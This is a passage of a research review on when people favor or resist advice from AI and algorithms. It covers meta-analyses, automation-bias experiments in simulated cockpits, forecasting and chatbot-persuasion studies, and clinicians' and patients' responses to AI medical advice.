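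The pooled studies included work by Logg and colleagues, but many had little to do with advice. These covered self-driving cars, news articles written by software, automated job interviews and restaurant robots.

Qin and colleagues split the results into four groups in their supplementary tables. The table below leaves out eight outliers, except in the last column, which comes from a separate analysis that divided the groups at the median ratings. An 80 percent prediction interval is the range in which the true effects of four out of five similar studies should fall.

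| AI seems more capable | Personal treatment seems necessary | Effects | Average d | 80% prediction interval | Average d, median cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 106 | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 | −0.36 |
| No | Yes | 181 | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 | −0.40 |
| No | No | 92 | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 | −0.70 |

The pattern remains after both changes, although without the outliers none of the three negative groups is as low as −0.50. The prediction intervals are a bigger reason for caution. The account describes averages well but is a poor guide to any particular task, because even where both conditions hold, about one study in five should find that people favor the human.

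Qin and colleagues also tried replacing their two ratings with ratings of how analytical or how emotional a task is. None of the new combinations predicted when people would favor AI, which suggests that the original pair measures something the replacements do not.

The meaning of this result is less certain because the participants did not supply the ratings. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* explains that coders judged how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the task called for personal treatment. Some of the studies are more than twenty years old, so a coder's impression of AI may not match what participants thought at the time. The reasoning may also be circular, since someone who would rather have a human do a job may rate AI as less capable of it for that reason.

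Appreciation was also stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, in countries with low unemployment, and when each participant saw only one source. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use, although comparing countries cannot show that educated individuals are more averse. Most important for reliance, appreciation was stronger in attitudes than in behavior. The 0.27 combines the two, so it probably overstates how far people favor AI when they have to act.

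### Mild resistance that has weakened over time

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from two decades of consumer research, with 76,142 participants. The average d was −0.21, a mild preference for humans over AI. Responses varied widely by subject, from −0.80 in transport to −0.12 in business operations, with law and public safety at −0.45.

The resistance has weakened, from an average of −0.42 in studies published from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the later period, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans (d = 0.02), but their feelings about it (−0.17) and their responses related to using it (−0.19) were still negative. Li, Lai and Wang (2025) found a similar trend in *From Tools to Agents*, a third synthesis, which covered 287 effects. The overall average was −0.15, and effects rose by about 0.02 a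 year after adjusting for other differences between the studies.

These trends come from comparing studies that used different tasks and software, so they may partly reflect what researchers chose to test. The newest article in Qin and colleagues' synthesis dates from 2022 and the newest in Zehnle and colleagues' from 2023, so they offer little evidence about people who use chatbots every day. A later paper, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, fits the trend in attitudes, but its AI adviser had no more effect on paid decisions than its human one.

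Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but the evidence for each feature of realism is weak. The average effect was −0.16 when participants had a real stake in their answers and −0.22 when they had none. It was −0.14 for actual behavior and −0.23 for other outcomes, but slightly more negative in field settings than elsewhere. None of these differences was statistically significant.

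### Why the syntheses sound different

The two syntheses have similar results overall, although Qin and colleagues emphasize the conditions under which people favor AI and Zehnle and colleagues report that people generally resist it. Weighting the four groups in the table by their number of effects gives an average of about −0.2, almost the same as Zehnle and colleagues found. The average is negative because most of the contexts that researchers have studied fail to meet at least one of Qin and colleagues' conditions.

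That average partly reflects who the human was. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, 355 of the 440 effects compared AI with an expert, and these averaged −0.27. Effects comparing AI with a non-expert averaged 0.01. Qin and colleagues did not test this difference. The difference helps explain why Logg and colleagues, whose human advisers were mostly anonymous peers, found appreciation when so much other work finds aversion. But the non-expert average is only about zero, so the choice of human cannot fully explain their result. Payment for accuracy may also contribute. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.36 higher when participants could earn something extra, as they could in many of the label experiments.

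The syntheses disagree more seriously about behavior. Qin and colleagues found less appreciation in behavior than in attitudes, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found no reliable difference. Li and colleagues also found no reliable difference in a simple comparison (−0.17 for behavior and −0.12 for attitudes), but behavior was 0.27 lower after they adjusted for 21 other features. Some of this disagreement comes from how the syntheses defined behavior. Li and colleagues included intentions to use AI, and classed 160 of their 287 effects as behavior. Only 67 of Zehnle and colleagues' effects measured what people actually did.

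Another meta-analysis, summarized in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people favored human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but had no clear preference when they only evaluated it. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision felt remote from their own lives.

The results for robots conflict. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found by far the strongest resistance to robots, at −0.83. *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of travel research, also found stronger aversion to AI with a body. Zehnle and colleagues had only 13 effects for robots, so their figure could easily depend on which robots those studies used.

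### What the account predicts for medicine

Patients may see AI as more capable than a doctor at some medical tasks but still want someone to consider their particular case. Qin and colleagues' account predicts that patients will be averse to AI for these tasks, however good the software is. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, attributes this aversion to people's wish to see themselves as unique and their belief that AI works by rote.

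The relevant group in the table averages −0.43, and its prediction interval lies entirely below zero. But that average comes from 27 effects, and the group isn't purely medical, since recommending a film can also combine capable AI with a need for personal treatment. Zehnle and colleagues' average for health care, from 55 effects, is −0.19, which is not clearly different from zero or from their average for business operations. Ana Valenzuela says in Esade's *Not all AI is created equal* that people respond better to any AI that signals an ability to recognize their uniqueness. The average is less negative with such a signal (−0.13) than without one (−0.24), but the difference could be due to chance.

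The gap in trust between doctors and AI can also vary by task within medicine. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians* asked men with prostate cancer to rate their trust from 0 to 10. The median was 8 for urologists and 6 for AI in healthcare. For reading scans and biopsies, it was 8 for the specialists and 7 for AI, and the median difference between each patient's two ratings was zero. This fits the account if interpreting a scan seems less personal than managing a man's cancer. The smaller gap may also reflect the wording of the questions, because "AI in healthcare" is much vaguer than AI trained to read a scan.

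The prediction of −0.43 is probably too pessimistic for decision support, where the software advises and a clinician decides. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, AI with extensive autonomy averaged −0.28 and AI with limited autonomy −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Li and colleagues also found that people accept AI more when it gives advice than when it carries out the task itself. Experiments on doctors who use AI are less consistent. According to *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, some found that patients accept these doctors as readily as doctors working alone, while others found that patients consider them less competent or empathetic.

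Clinicians and their patients may also see the same task differently. MIT Sloan makes this point about hiring, where a recruiter may regard sorting résumés as impersonal while the applicants feel it is about them. Similarly, a doctor who reads dozens of scans a day might see a scan as a routine measurement, while the patient sees a decision about her own body. The account could then predict that the same software would meet with appreciation from the doctor and aversion from the patient.

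### Preference without a standard of accuracy

None of these syntheses measures whether people relied on AI more than its accuracy justified. Like the label experiments, they compare responses to two sources, and Cohen's d does not account for how accurate the advice was.

Zehnle and colleagues came closest to the question by recording how the AI's performance compared with the human's, which they could do for 165 of their 440 effects. The average effect was −0.53 when the AI was worse, −0.23 when it was equally good and −0.11 when it was better. People thus took performance into account, but on average they did not favor the AI even when it was better, which looks like under-reliance. However, most of the outcomes were opinions or intentions, and people may want a human for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone to hold responsible.

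People who generally prefer humans can still rely too much on bad software. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that people may underuse good systems and over-rely on deficient ones.

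## What people do when an automated adviser is wrong

Experiments with planted errors test for over-reliance more directly. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an early one in 1999 that used a simulated cockpit.

### Accurate gauges and a fallible aid

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft on a moving target, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or one of four gauges went into the red. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always right.

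Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of those events. Students with the aid also carried out 65 percent of its wrong instructions, although the map or gauges in front of them contradicted every one.

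Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, evidently describes the same experiment and gives averages that show how useful the aid was. The figure for unaided students in the third row comes from subtracting the other rows from the total.

| Events | Number | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
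| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

On balance the aid helped. Students who had it handled 11 more of the 88 events it got right than unaided students did, and about 6 fewer of the 12 it got wrong. If they had done as well as unaided students on those 12, they would have handled about 95 of the 100 events, so the aid's failures cancelled more than half of its possible benefit. At these rates, an aid that failed on more than about one event in five would leave people worse off than no aid, unless its failures made them more careful.

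Obeying the wrong instructions counts as over-reliance even by the strict standard of Guo and colleagues, which compares people's decisions with those of a rational person who has the same information. The students knew that the gauges were always right, so they had no good reason to follow the aid when the gauges contradicted it, however accurate the aid was. Their only excuse is that checking the gauges took attention away from the joystick, and they had little at stake beyond course credit.

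The students followed the aid too often even though they underestimated its accuracy. It announced 94 percent of events, and 94 percent of its instructions were right, but on average the students estimated both figures at about 82 percent.

Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who acts on a false alarm may therefore believe that the other instruments supported it.

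Skitka repeated the flight task with 144 students, some alone and some with a co-pilot who shared the monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students who flew alone.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known research on algorithms that err seems to show that people rely on them too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reports five experiments on what people do after seeing a statistical model make mistakes. In three of them, participants played an admissions officer and used application data to predict the percentile at which business students had finished in their class. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, a task that Logg and colleagues later used.

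Four of the experiments divided participants into four groups before the forecasts that counted toward a bonus. One group saw the model's forecasts for 10 or 15 cases, each followed by the true result. Another made its own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was another participant.

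People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it in all four experiments. Those who saw both sets of forecasts chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform, by about 40 percentage points in the first experiment, 12 to 16 points in the airline task and 23 points when the alternative was another participant. These figures are rough estimates from the published test statistics, assuming that 30 to 70 percent of participants chose the model overall.

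People turned away from the model even though its forecasts were more accurate than human ones. Human errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the student task and 90 to 97 percent larger in the airline task. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 percent saw the model outperform the human forecasts.

These findings are consistent with algorithm appreciation, because participants favored the model before seeing any forecasts. In the first experiment, those who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and their confidence in themselves at 2.70. Those who had seen only the model's results gave ratings of 2.49 and 2.60. Most label experiments measure people before they have seen any forecasts. Logg and colleagues' version of the airline task did the same, and most participants chose the algorithm over themselves.

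Participants who saw the model err had more accurate beliefs about it. In the first experiment, people who had seen nothing thought that 47 percent of its forecasts would fall within five percentiles of the truth, while people who had seen only the model's results thought 28 percent would. Judging by the bonuses, which paid a dollar for each forecast that close, the true figure was about 18 percent. But participants also thought that 27 to 37 percent of their own forecasts were that good, when the true figure was about 14 percent. People who had seen only the model's mistakes therefore had a less inflated estimate of its accuracy but still overestimated their own.

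Even so, beliefs don't fully explain the choice. People in this experiment who saw both sets of forecasts still rated the model slightly higher than themselves (37 percent to 32). Across the experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform.

Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* reports a later interpretation by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti. They suggest that people will risk a very bad forecast for a better chance of a very good one, and so prefer human forecasters, whose accuracy varies more. That may hold for some tasks, but it fits the airline experiments poorly. Even after seeing the model err, participants in those experiments thought it was more likely than they were to get the forecast for a state exactly right.

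### A chatbot that argues for the wrong answer

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested advisers that could defend their advice, unlike the flight aid and the forecasting model. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. The researchers chose hard questions, and students who tried them beforehand got 47 percent right, which is no better than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered again.

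The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, true or false. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. In the conditions with feedback, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

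The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question, according to its record on the first four.

| Experiment | Participants | Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser right 100% | Right 50% | Right 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
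| 3 | 106 students | One they had right and were almost certain of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | One they had right and were almost certain of | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 online adults | One they were confident about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | 123 online adults | One they were confident about | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Jones and colleagues conclude that people given feedback learned to trust helpful models more than unhelpful ones, 67 percent of the time against 21 percent. Both figures come from the fifth question of the third experiment, and both count people whom the adviser misled. Every student had started that question with the right answer, at an average confidence of 95 percent, and the adviser then argued for the wrong one. Among students whose adviser had a perfect record until then, 67 percent gave up their correct answer.

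That harmed them, but it is not clearly over-reliance. They had just learned that the adviser was right four times out of four, including twice when they had confidently given the wrong answer. Their confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Across the four experiments, 45 percent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

The figures of 48 and 38 percent come from the same experiment without feedback, and the difference between them could easily be chance. The adviser's record made no detectable difference, so the figures are not evidence that students preferred the bad adviser. Students who never learned the answers had no record to go on, only a warning that the adviser might not always be correct. On questions this hard, deferring to a well-informed chatbot might have been sensible, although here it led nearly half of them from a right answer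 to a wrong one.

The best evidence of over-reliance is in the first experiment, where 61 percent of participants who learned that the adviser had been wrong four times out of four still adopted its next answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent would have switched anyway, because the fifth question was the one they felt least sure about, but 61 percent is significantly higher. As with the flight aid, people followed the adviser despite their low opinion of it. Participants in this group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average.

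In the fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83 percent of the time and with human advisers 65 percent of the time. These figures cover all five conversations, including those in which the adviser defended the participant's existing answer. The gap isn't evidence of algorithm appreciation, because the advice itself differed. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had. Nearly everyone with an AI adviser guessed that it was an AI, but so did about half of those with a human adviser, and they were about as easy to persuade as the others with a human adviser.

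The advisers' messages probably explain most of the gap. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often didn't know the subject. Even when their assigned answer was true, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with 5 percent for the AI. One said Mount Everest was not even a mile tall. Human advisers with expertise, such as physics teachers, might have done much better.

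The first three experiments used students at a single American university, and none of the four paid participants for accuracy. The fourth recruited a broader group of adults but gave all of them feedback, so the results without feedback come only from students. The chatbots were also instructed to give false information, and unintended errors may be easier or harder to spot.

### Why people go along with bad advice

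High initial trust is part of the explanation. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before the AI had a track record, 83 percent of participants who disagreed with it switched to its answer. Participants in one of the airline experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. The students in the flight task had modest expectations of their aid but still followed it, so people can over-rely on advice without trusting it too much at the start.

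The third experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that people can gain trust in AI over time, although the researchers conclude that people only lose it. When the adviser had a perfect record, 38 percent of students followed its wrong advice without feedback and 67 percent did so with feedback, a statistically significant difference. In an exploratory comparison in the fourth experiment, a perfect record raised the AI's success rate from 74 to 90 percent.

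Lack of feedback has the clearest support as a cause, because the third experiment randomly assigned whether students received feedback. Those who received none still noticed some of the falsehoods. When they disagreed with the adviser during the first four conversations, they switched to its answer 81 percent of the time if it was true and 48 percent if it was false. But the false claims didn't reduce their trust in the adviser later. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

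Feedback does not always bring reliance to the right level, though. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the model make mistakes and responded by choosing a human forecaster who made bigger ones. To use feedback well, people need to know how often they would have been wrong themselves, and to judge their own mistakes and the model's by the same standard.

Every glance at the gauges interrupted the tracking, which could explain the errors in the flight task. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Mosier and colleagues found that professional pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors, but trying to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Perhaps careful people both feel accountable and check.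 Participants in Jones and colleagues' study were not allowed to consult outside sources, so they could check only by thinking. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking were a little harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points per standard deviation. None of these experiments varied how hard it was to check.

The evidence on workload is weaker. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people accept a model's output unchecked when a task demands more attention than they have. But in the flight task, students with the aid found the work just as difficult as students without it, and those who found it easy followed more of the wrong instructions. Time pressure had a small effect in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology experiment, where average reliance on AI advice rose from 0.49 without a time limit to 0.55 with one. That rise might be justified,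 because the advice deserves more weight if people in a hurry make worse first estimates.

Argument made advice much more persuasive. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, 42 percent of students who discussed the fifth question with the chatbot adopted the wrong answer, compared with 17 percent of those who received only a one-line message presenting that answer as correct. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that users mistake a fluent, confident style for reliability, and that a chatbot's agreeableness discourages them from checking. Flattery was correlated with success in the conversations, but it can't have been essential, because GPT-5 flattered participants in only 8 percent of comparable conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5, and still won over 90 percent of participants after a perfect record. Students also obeyed most of the flight aid's wrong instructions, although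 it offered no arguments.

The chatbot's arguments may also explain why people kept listening to it when it was wrong half the time, yet abandoned a good forecasting model. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to decide whether to rely on the model before they saw the forecasts that would count. The chatbot's users decided on each question after hearing its argument, which could persuade them even after earlier mistakes.

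Confidence in their own answers made people less likely to follow advice, especially bad advice. Jones and colleagues estimate that AI advisers persuaded 82 percent of people who had the right answer and were 50 percent confident in it, but only 60 percent of those who were 90 percent confident. Among people who had the wrong answer, the corresponding figures were 83 and 77 percent. Self-rated expertise did not make people harder to persuade.

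Overconfidence can also cause under-reliance. In *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI, and those who overestimated their own performance relied too little on the advice. The same tendency might have helped them if the adviser had usually been wrong.

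## Whether clinicians and patients give AI advice more weight than human advice

In most label experiments, the human adviser was an anonymous peer. In medicine, the alternative to a computer's advice is usually a professional's, and the person taking the advice may also be a professional. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested how 265 doctors in the United States and Canada responded to these two sources of advice when diagnosing patients from chest X-rays.

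### Chest X-rays with advice from an AI or a radiologist

The sample consisted of 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training than radiologists in reading them. Each doctor saw eight cases, each with a short patient history, an X-ray they could enlarge, and a suggested diagnosis with supporting findings. The suggestion was right in six cases and wrong in two.

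Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and others that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. They described both as performing on par with experts in the field, so doctors had no stated reason to expect better advice from one than from the other. This avoids a weakness of many label experiments.

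The doctors rated the advice on 7-point scales for agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the source again. They also either accepted the suggested diagnosis or gave their own. The acceptance rates in the table are estimated from the published accuracy figures and the shares of doctors who accepted both or neither of the wrong suggestions.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency medicine |
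|---|---|---|
| Extra rating points for the human label | 0.53 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Rating points lost when the advice was wrong | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Right suggestions accepted | about 90% | about 75% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | about 50% | about 62% |
| Doctors who accepted both wrong suggestions | 28% | 42% |
| Doctors who rejected both | 28% | 17% |

Radiologists rated the same advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI. The other doctors showed no significant preference, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Labeling the advice as AI-generated had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group.

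That comparison alone could miss a difference in reliance. If doctors followed the AI more readily than the radiologist, the AI label would make them more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects would partly cancel out. A better test is whether the label's effect on accuracy differed between right and wrong advice. The difference was not significant in either group (p = 0.394 for radiologists and 0.105 for the others). Judging by the published standard errors, though, the experiment could have missed a gap of about ten percentage points in how often doctors followed the two sources.

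Gaube and colleagues found that doctors over-relied on advice, accepting at least half of the wrong suggestions even with the X-ray in front of them. There is no good evidence that the doctors also showed algorithm appreciation by accepting more advice when it was labelled as coming from AI.

The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't rule out that some doctors would have made the same mistakes unaided. But accuracy was 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice among radiologists, and 38 points lower among the other doctors. The difficulty of particular X-rays can't explain these gaps, because the researchers varied which cases came with wrong advice. The true harm may have been greater, because the researchers counted any rejection of a wrong suggestion as a correct diagnosis, even if the doctor's own diagnosis was also wrong.

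It is less clear whether the doctors followed the advice too often overall. Accepting every suggestion would have produced the right diagnosis in 75 percent of cases. Radiologists averaged about 80 percent and the other doctors about 66 percent, so the non-specialists would have done better by never disagreeing. They mainly struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones, and accepted wrong ones almost as often as right ones, although they were less confident in their diagnosis when it was wrong.

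The experiment took 10 to 15 minutes online, and mistakes could not harm patients, so the doctors may have been less careful than they are at work. They also saw the advice together with the case. As Gaube and colleagues note, doctors normally look at a case themselves before consulting a colleague, whereas seeing software's advice first may lead them to look for evidence that confirms it.

### What clinicians say about AI advice and what they do with it

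A more recent randomized study of internal medicine faculty also found no preference for either source in their decisions. According to the news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), physicians rated consultation advice equally highly and adopted it at nearly identical rates whether they believed it came from an AI or a human specialist. The non-radiologists in the X-ray experiment responded similarly. Doctors may be more critical of AI advice in their own specialty, but comparing two studies with different tasks is weak evidence for that. Equal adoption rates also don't show whether the physicians adopted the right recommendations.

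Other evidence of clinicians' aversion to AI comes mainly from ratings. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked physicians to judge two sets of answers to 150 medical questions from a telemedicine website, one written by doctors on the site and the other by the language model GPT-3. Six physicians who didn't know the source gave the two sets ratings that did not differ significantly in accuracy, strength or completeness. Three who did know rated the AI's answers lower on all three measures. But the researchers had not assigned physicians to the two groups at random, and the three had already judged the AI's answers in an earlier stage, so knowing the source may not explain the whole difference.

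In a Swedish study of psychological advice, *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) gave 43 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists readers' letters from a newspaper advice column, each with an expert's published reply and one by GPT-4. Without being told which was which, the participants guessed correctly 45 percent of the time, no better than chance. On a 5-point scale, replies they believed came from an expert averaged 3.75 for scientific quality and 4.12 for emotional empathy, compared with 2.93 and 2.42 for replies they attributed to AI. It is uncertain whether believing that an expert wrote a reply led participants to rate it higher, or whether thinking well of a reply led them to attribute it to an expert.

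Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards experts, but the clinicians may simply have assumed that an expert wrote the reply they preferred. They rated the AI's replies higher than the experts' for emotional empathy (3.45 against 3.05) and about equally for scientific quality. The results show that these clinicians expected good advice to come from a human, but they don't show that labelling a reply as human would have made the clinicians rate the same reply higher.

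Clinicians may also have social reasons to express doubts about AI. Medical Economics (2025) describes a randomized experiment in which 276 clinicians rated a physician's skill and competence lower if the physician appeared to rely on generative AI for a treatment decision. Ratings were also lower, but by less, if the physician used it only to verify a decision. If doctors know that colleagues think this way, some may criticize AI advice in public but follow it in private. Gaube and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that radiologists gave the ratings they thought were expected of them.

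### How lay people decide whether to accept advice on an X-ray

Counting accepted suggestions may miss hesitation that doesn't change the final decision. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, looked for such hesitation by measuring response times. In each of two experiments, 46 members of the public saw X-rays of arms, legs, hands and feet with the advice "fractured" or "not fractured", and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The advice was right about 65 percent of the time in the first experiment and 60 percent in the second.

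In one half of each experiment, the advice supposedly came from an AI. In the other half, it supposedly came from other participants (first experiment) or trained radiologists (second experiment).

The researchers analyzed the responses with a model that treats each decision as a race between agreeing and disagreeing. As a person looks at the image, evidence builds up for each response, and the first to reach its threshold wins. Distrust of AI could make evidence for agreeing build up more slowly, or make agreeing start further from its threshold, as it would for someone already inclined to disagree. It could also raise the thresholds for both responses, so that the person takes more time and needs more evidence before making any decision.

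The results mostly fit a higher threshold for AI advice. Participants responded to AI advice 90 milliseconds more slowly than to other participants' advice and 47 milliseconds more slowly than to radiologists' advice. Evidence seemed to build up at the same rate for every source. In the first experiment, the probability under the model that the threshold was higher for AI was 82 to 99 percent, depending on the response and whether the advice was right. The evidence was weaker in the second experiment, where the probability was 70 to 83 percent in three comparisons and 31 percent in the fourth.

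Van Maanen and colleagues call the higher threshold for both responses algorithm aversion, but it means more caution, which is different from giving the advice less weight. Participants in the first experiment agreed with AI and human advice equally often. The only clear difference came in the second experiment, when the advice correctly said that a bone was not fractured. Participants agreed with that advice 92 percent of the time when it came from radiologists and 88 percent when it came from the AI.

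The researchers estimate that participants' general inclination to agree with advice was 5 to 30 times as large as the source label's effect on the threshold. Some inclination to agree is reasonable when most of the advice is right, and participants still rejected about three quarters of the wrong advice. This was better than the doctors did in the chest X-ray experiment, but the researchers had chosen fractures that were easy to see.

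### Patients and the public

Ratings by the public show a more consistent preference for humans. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people resist algorithmic advice, from Promberger and Baron (2006) and from Longoni and colleagues (2019), who ran the stress-diagnosis experiment. In another study, described by Van Maanen and colleagues, participants preferred to have a human radiologist interpret MRI scans, although they knew the algorithm was more accurate.

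More recent experiments use written advice like that from chatbots. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde reported two preregistered studies with 2,280 participants in total. Participants read identical medical advice that supposedly came from an AI, a human physician, or a physician working with AI. They considered the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they believed AI was involved, with or without a physician, than when they believed it came from a physician alone.

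In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) randomly assigned 1,502 US adults to be told that advice came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Each participant read three conversations, in which a fictional person asked about eating eggs with high cholesterol, going to hospital with chest discomfort, and freezing her eggs to have children later. The table shows average ratings, and its first two columns cover only the cholesterol and chest conversations.

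| Source named | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Person should follow it (1–4) | Competence of the source (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |

The human nurse scored highest on every measure, but the lead over the AI nurse was smaller when the question was closer to whether to act on the advice. The lead was 0.58 standard deviations for competence. If responses varied as much as they did in the egg-freezing conversation, it was roughly a third of a standard deviation for the credibility of the advice and a fifth for whether the person should follow it. The last figure is close to the average preference for humans that Zehnle and colleagues found in consumer research. It may overstate the gap in everyday settings, where people can overlook a label, because Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone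 who could not say where the advice came from.

Describing the AI as a medical specialist didn't improve its ratings, which were similar for the AI nurse and ChatGPT. The preference for the human nurse also didn't differ reliably between the cholesterol question and the more urgent one about chest discomfort.

The content of the advice mattered at least as much as its source. Landrum and colleagues wrote intuitive and counterintuitive versions of the advice on cholesterol and on chest discomfort, all medically accurate. For chest discomfort, some participants read that the person should get emergency care, and others that it was probably acid reflux. Counterintuitive advice scored 0.34 points lower for credibility and 0.28 points lower for whether the person should follow it, whatever its source. People may therefore reject accurate advice because it surprises them, although it is reasonable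 to be wary of advice to stay at home with chest discomfort.

People who were sceptical of doctors and confident in managing their own health rated the AI nurse as more competent than other participants did. The correlation was weak (0.18), and there was no such relationship for ChatGPT. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an average preference for human advice can hide a minority with different views.

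People can also think less of advice they would otherwise like when they know it came from an AI. Healio's *Reassuring findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025) describes a survey in which participants judged replies to a medication refill request, a question about side effects and a scan showing possible cancer. Doctors wrote some of the replies and ChatGPT wrote others, and the researchers randomly varied whether participants were told who wrote them. According to Medical Economics' *Patients prefer AI-generated portal messages* (2025), participants preferred the AI's messages but were more satisfied when they thought a clinician had written them. Telling them that an AI was the author reduced satisfaction only slightly. *Me vs. the machine?* (Osborne and Bailey, 2025) found the same kind of penalty for dating advice.

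An AI's opinion can affect how patients view their doctor, even if they prefer doctors to AI. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) reports an experiment in which 135 US adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor who consulted an AI for a second opinion. Participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI agreed with it. When the AI disagreed, they perceived more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. The experiment did not compare the AI's second opinion with one from a human.

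### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

People can trust a poor medical answer without knowing that an AI wrote it. Shekar and colleagues had 96 members of the public judge answers from doctors on a telemedicine website and from GPT-3 without telling them the source. Four physicians had sorted the AI's answers into high and low accuracy. Participants considered 95 percent of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87 percent of the low-accuracy ones and 81 percent of the doctors' answers. Their willingness to follow the advice if they were the patient averaged 4.00, 3.85 and 3.68 out of 5, in the same order, but these differences were not significant.

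The experiment did not show algorithm appreciation, although the study's title describes people as "over trusting" AI answers. Participants could not have favored the AI because of its label, and when another group tried to guess who had written each answer, they were right only about half the time. The first group may have been responding to the writing, since participants found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors'.

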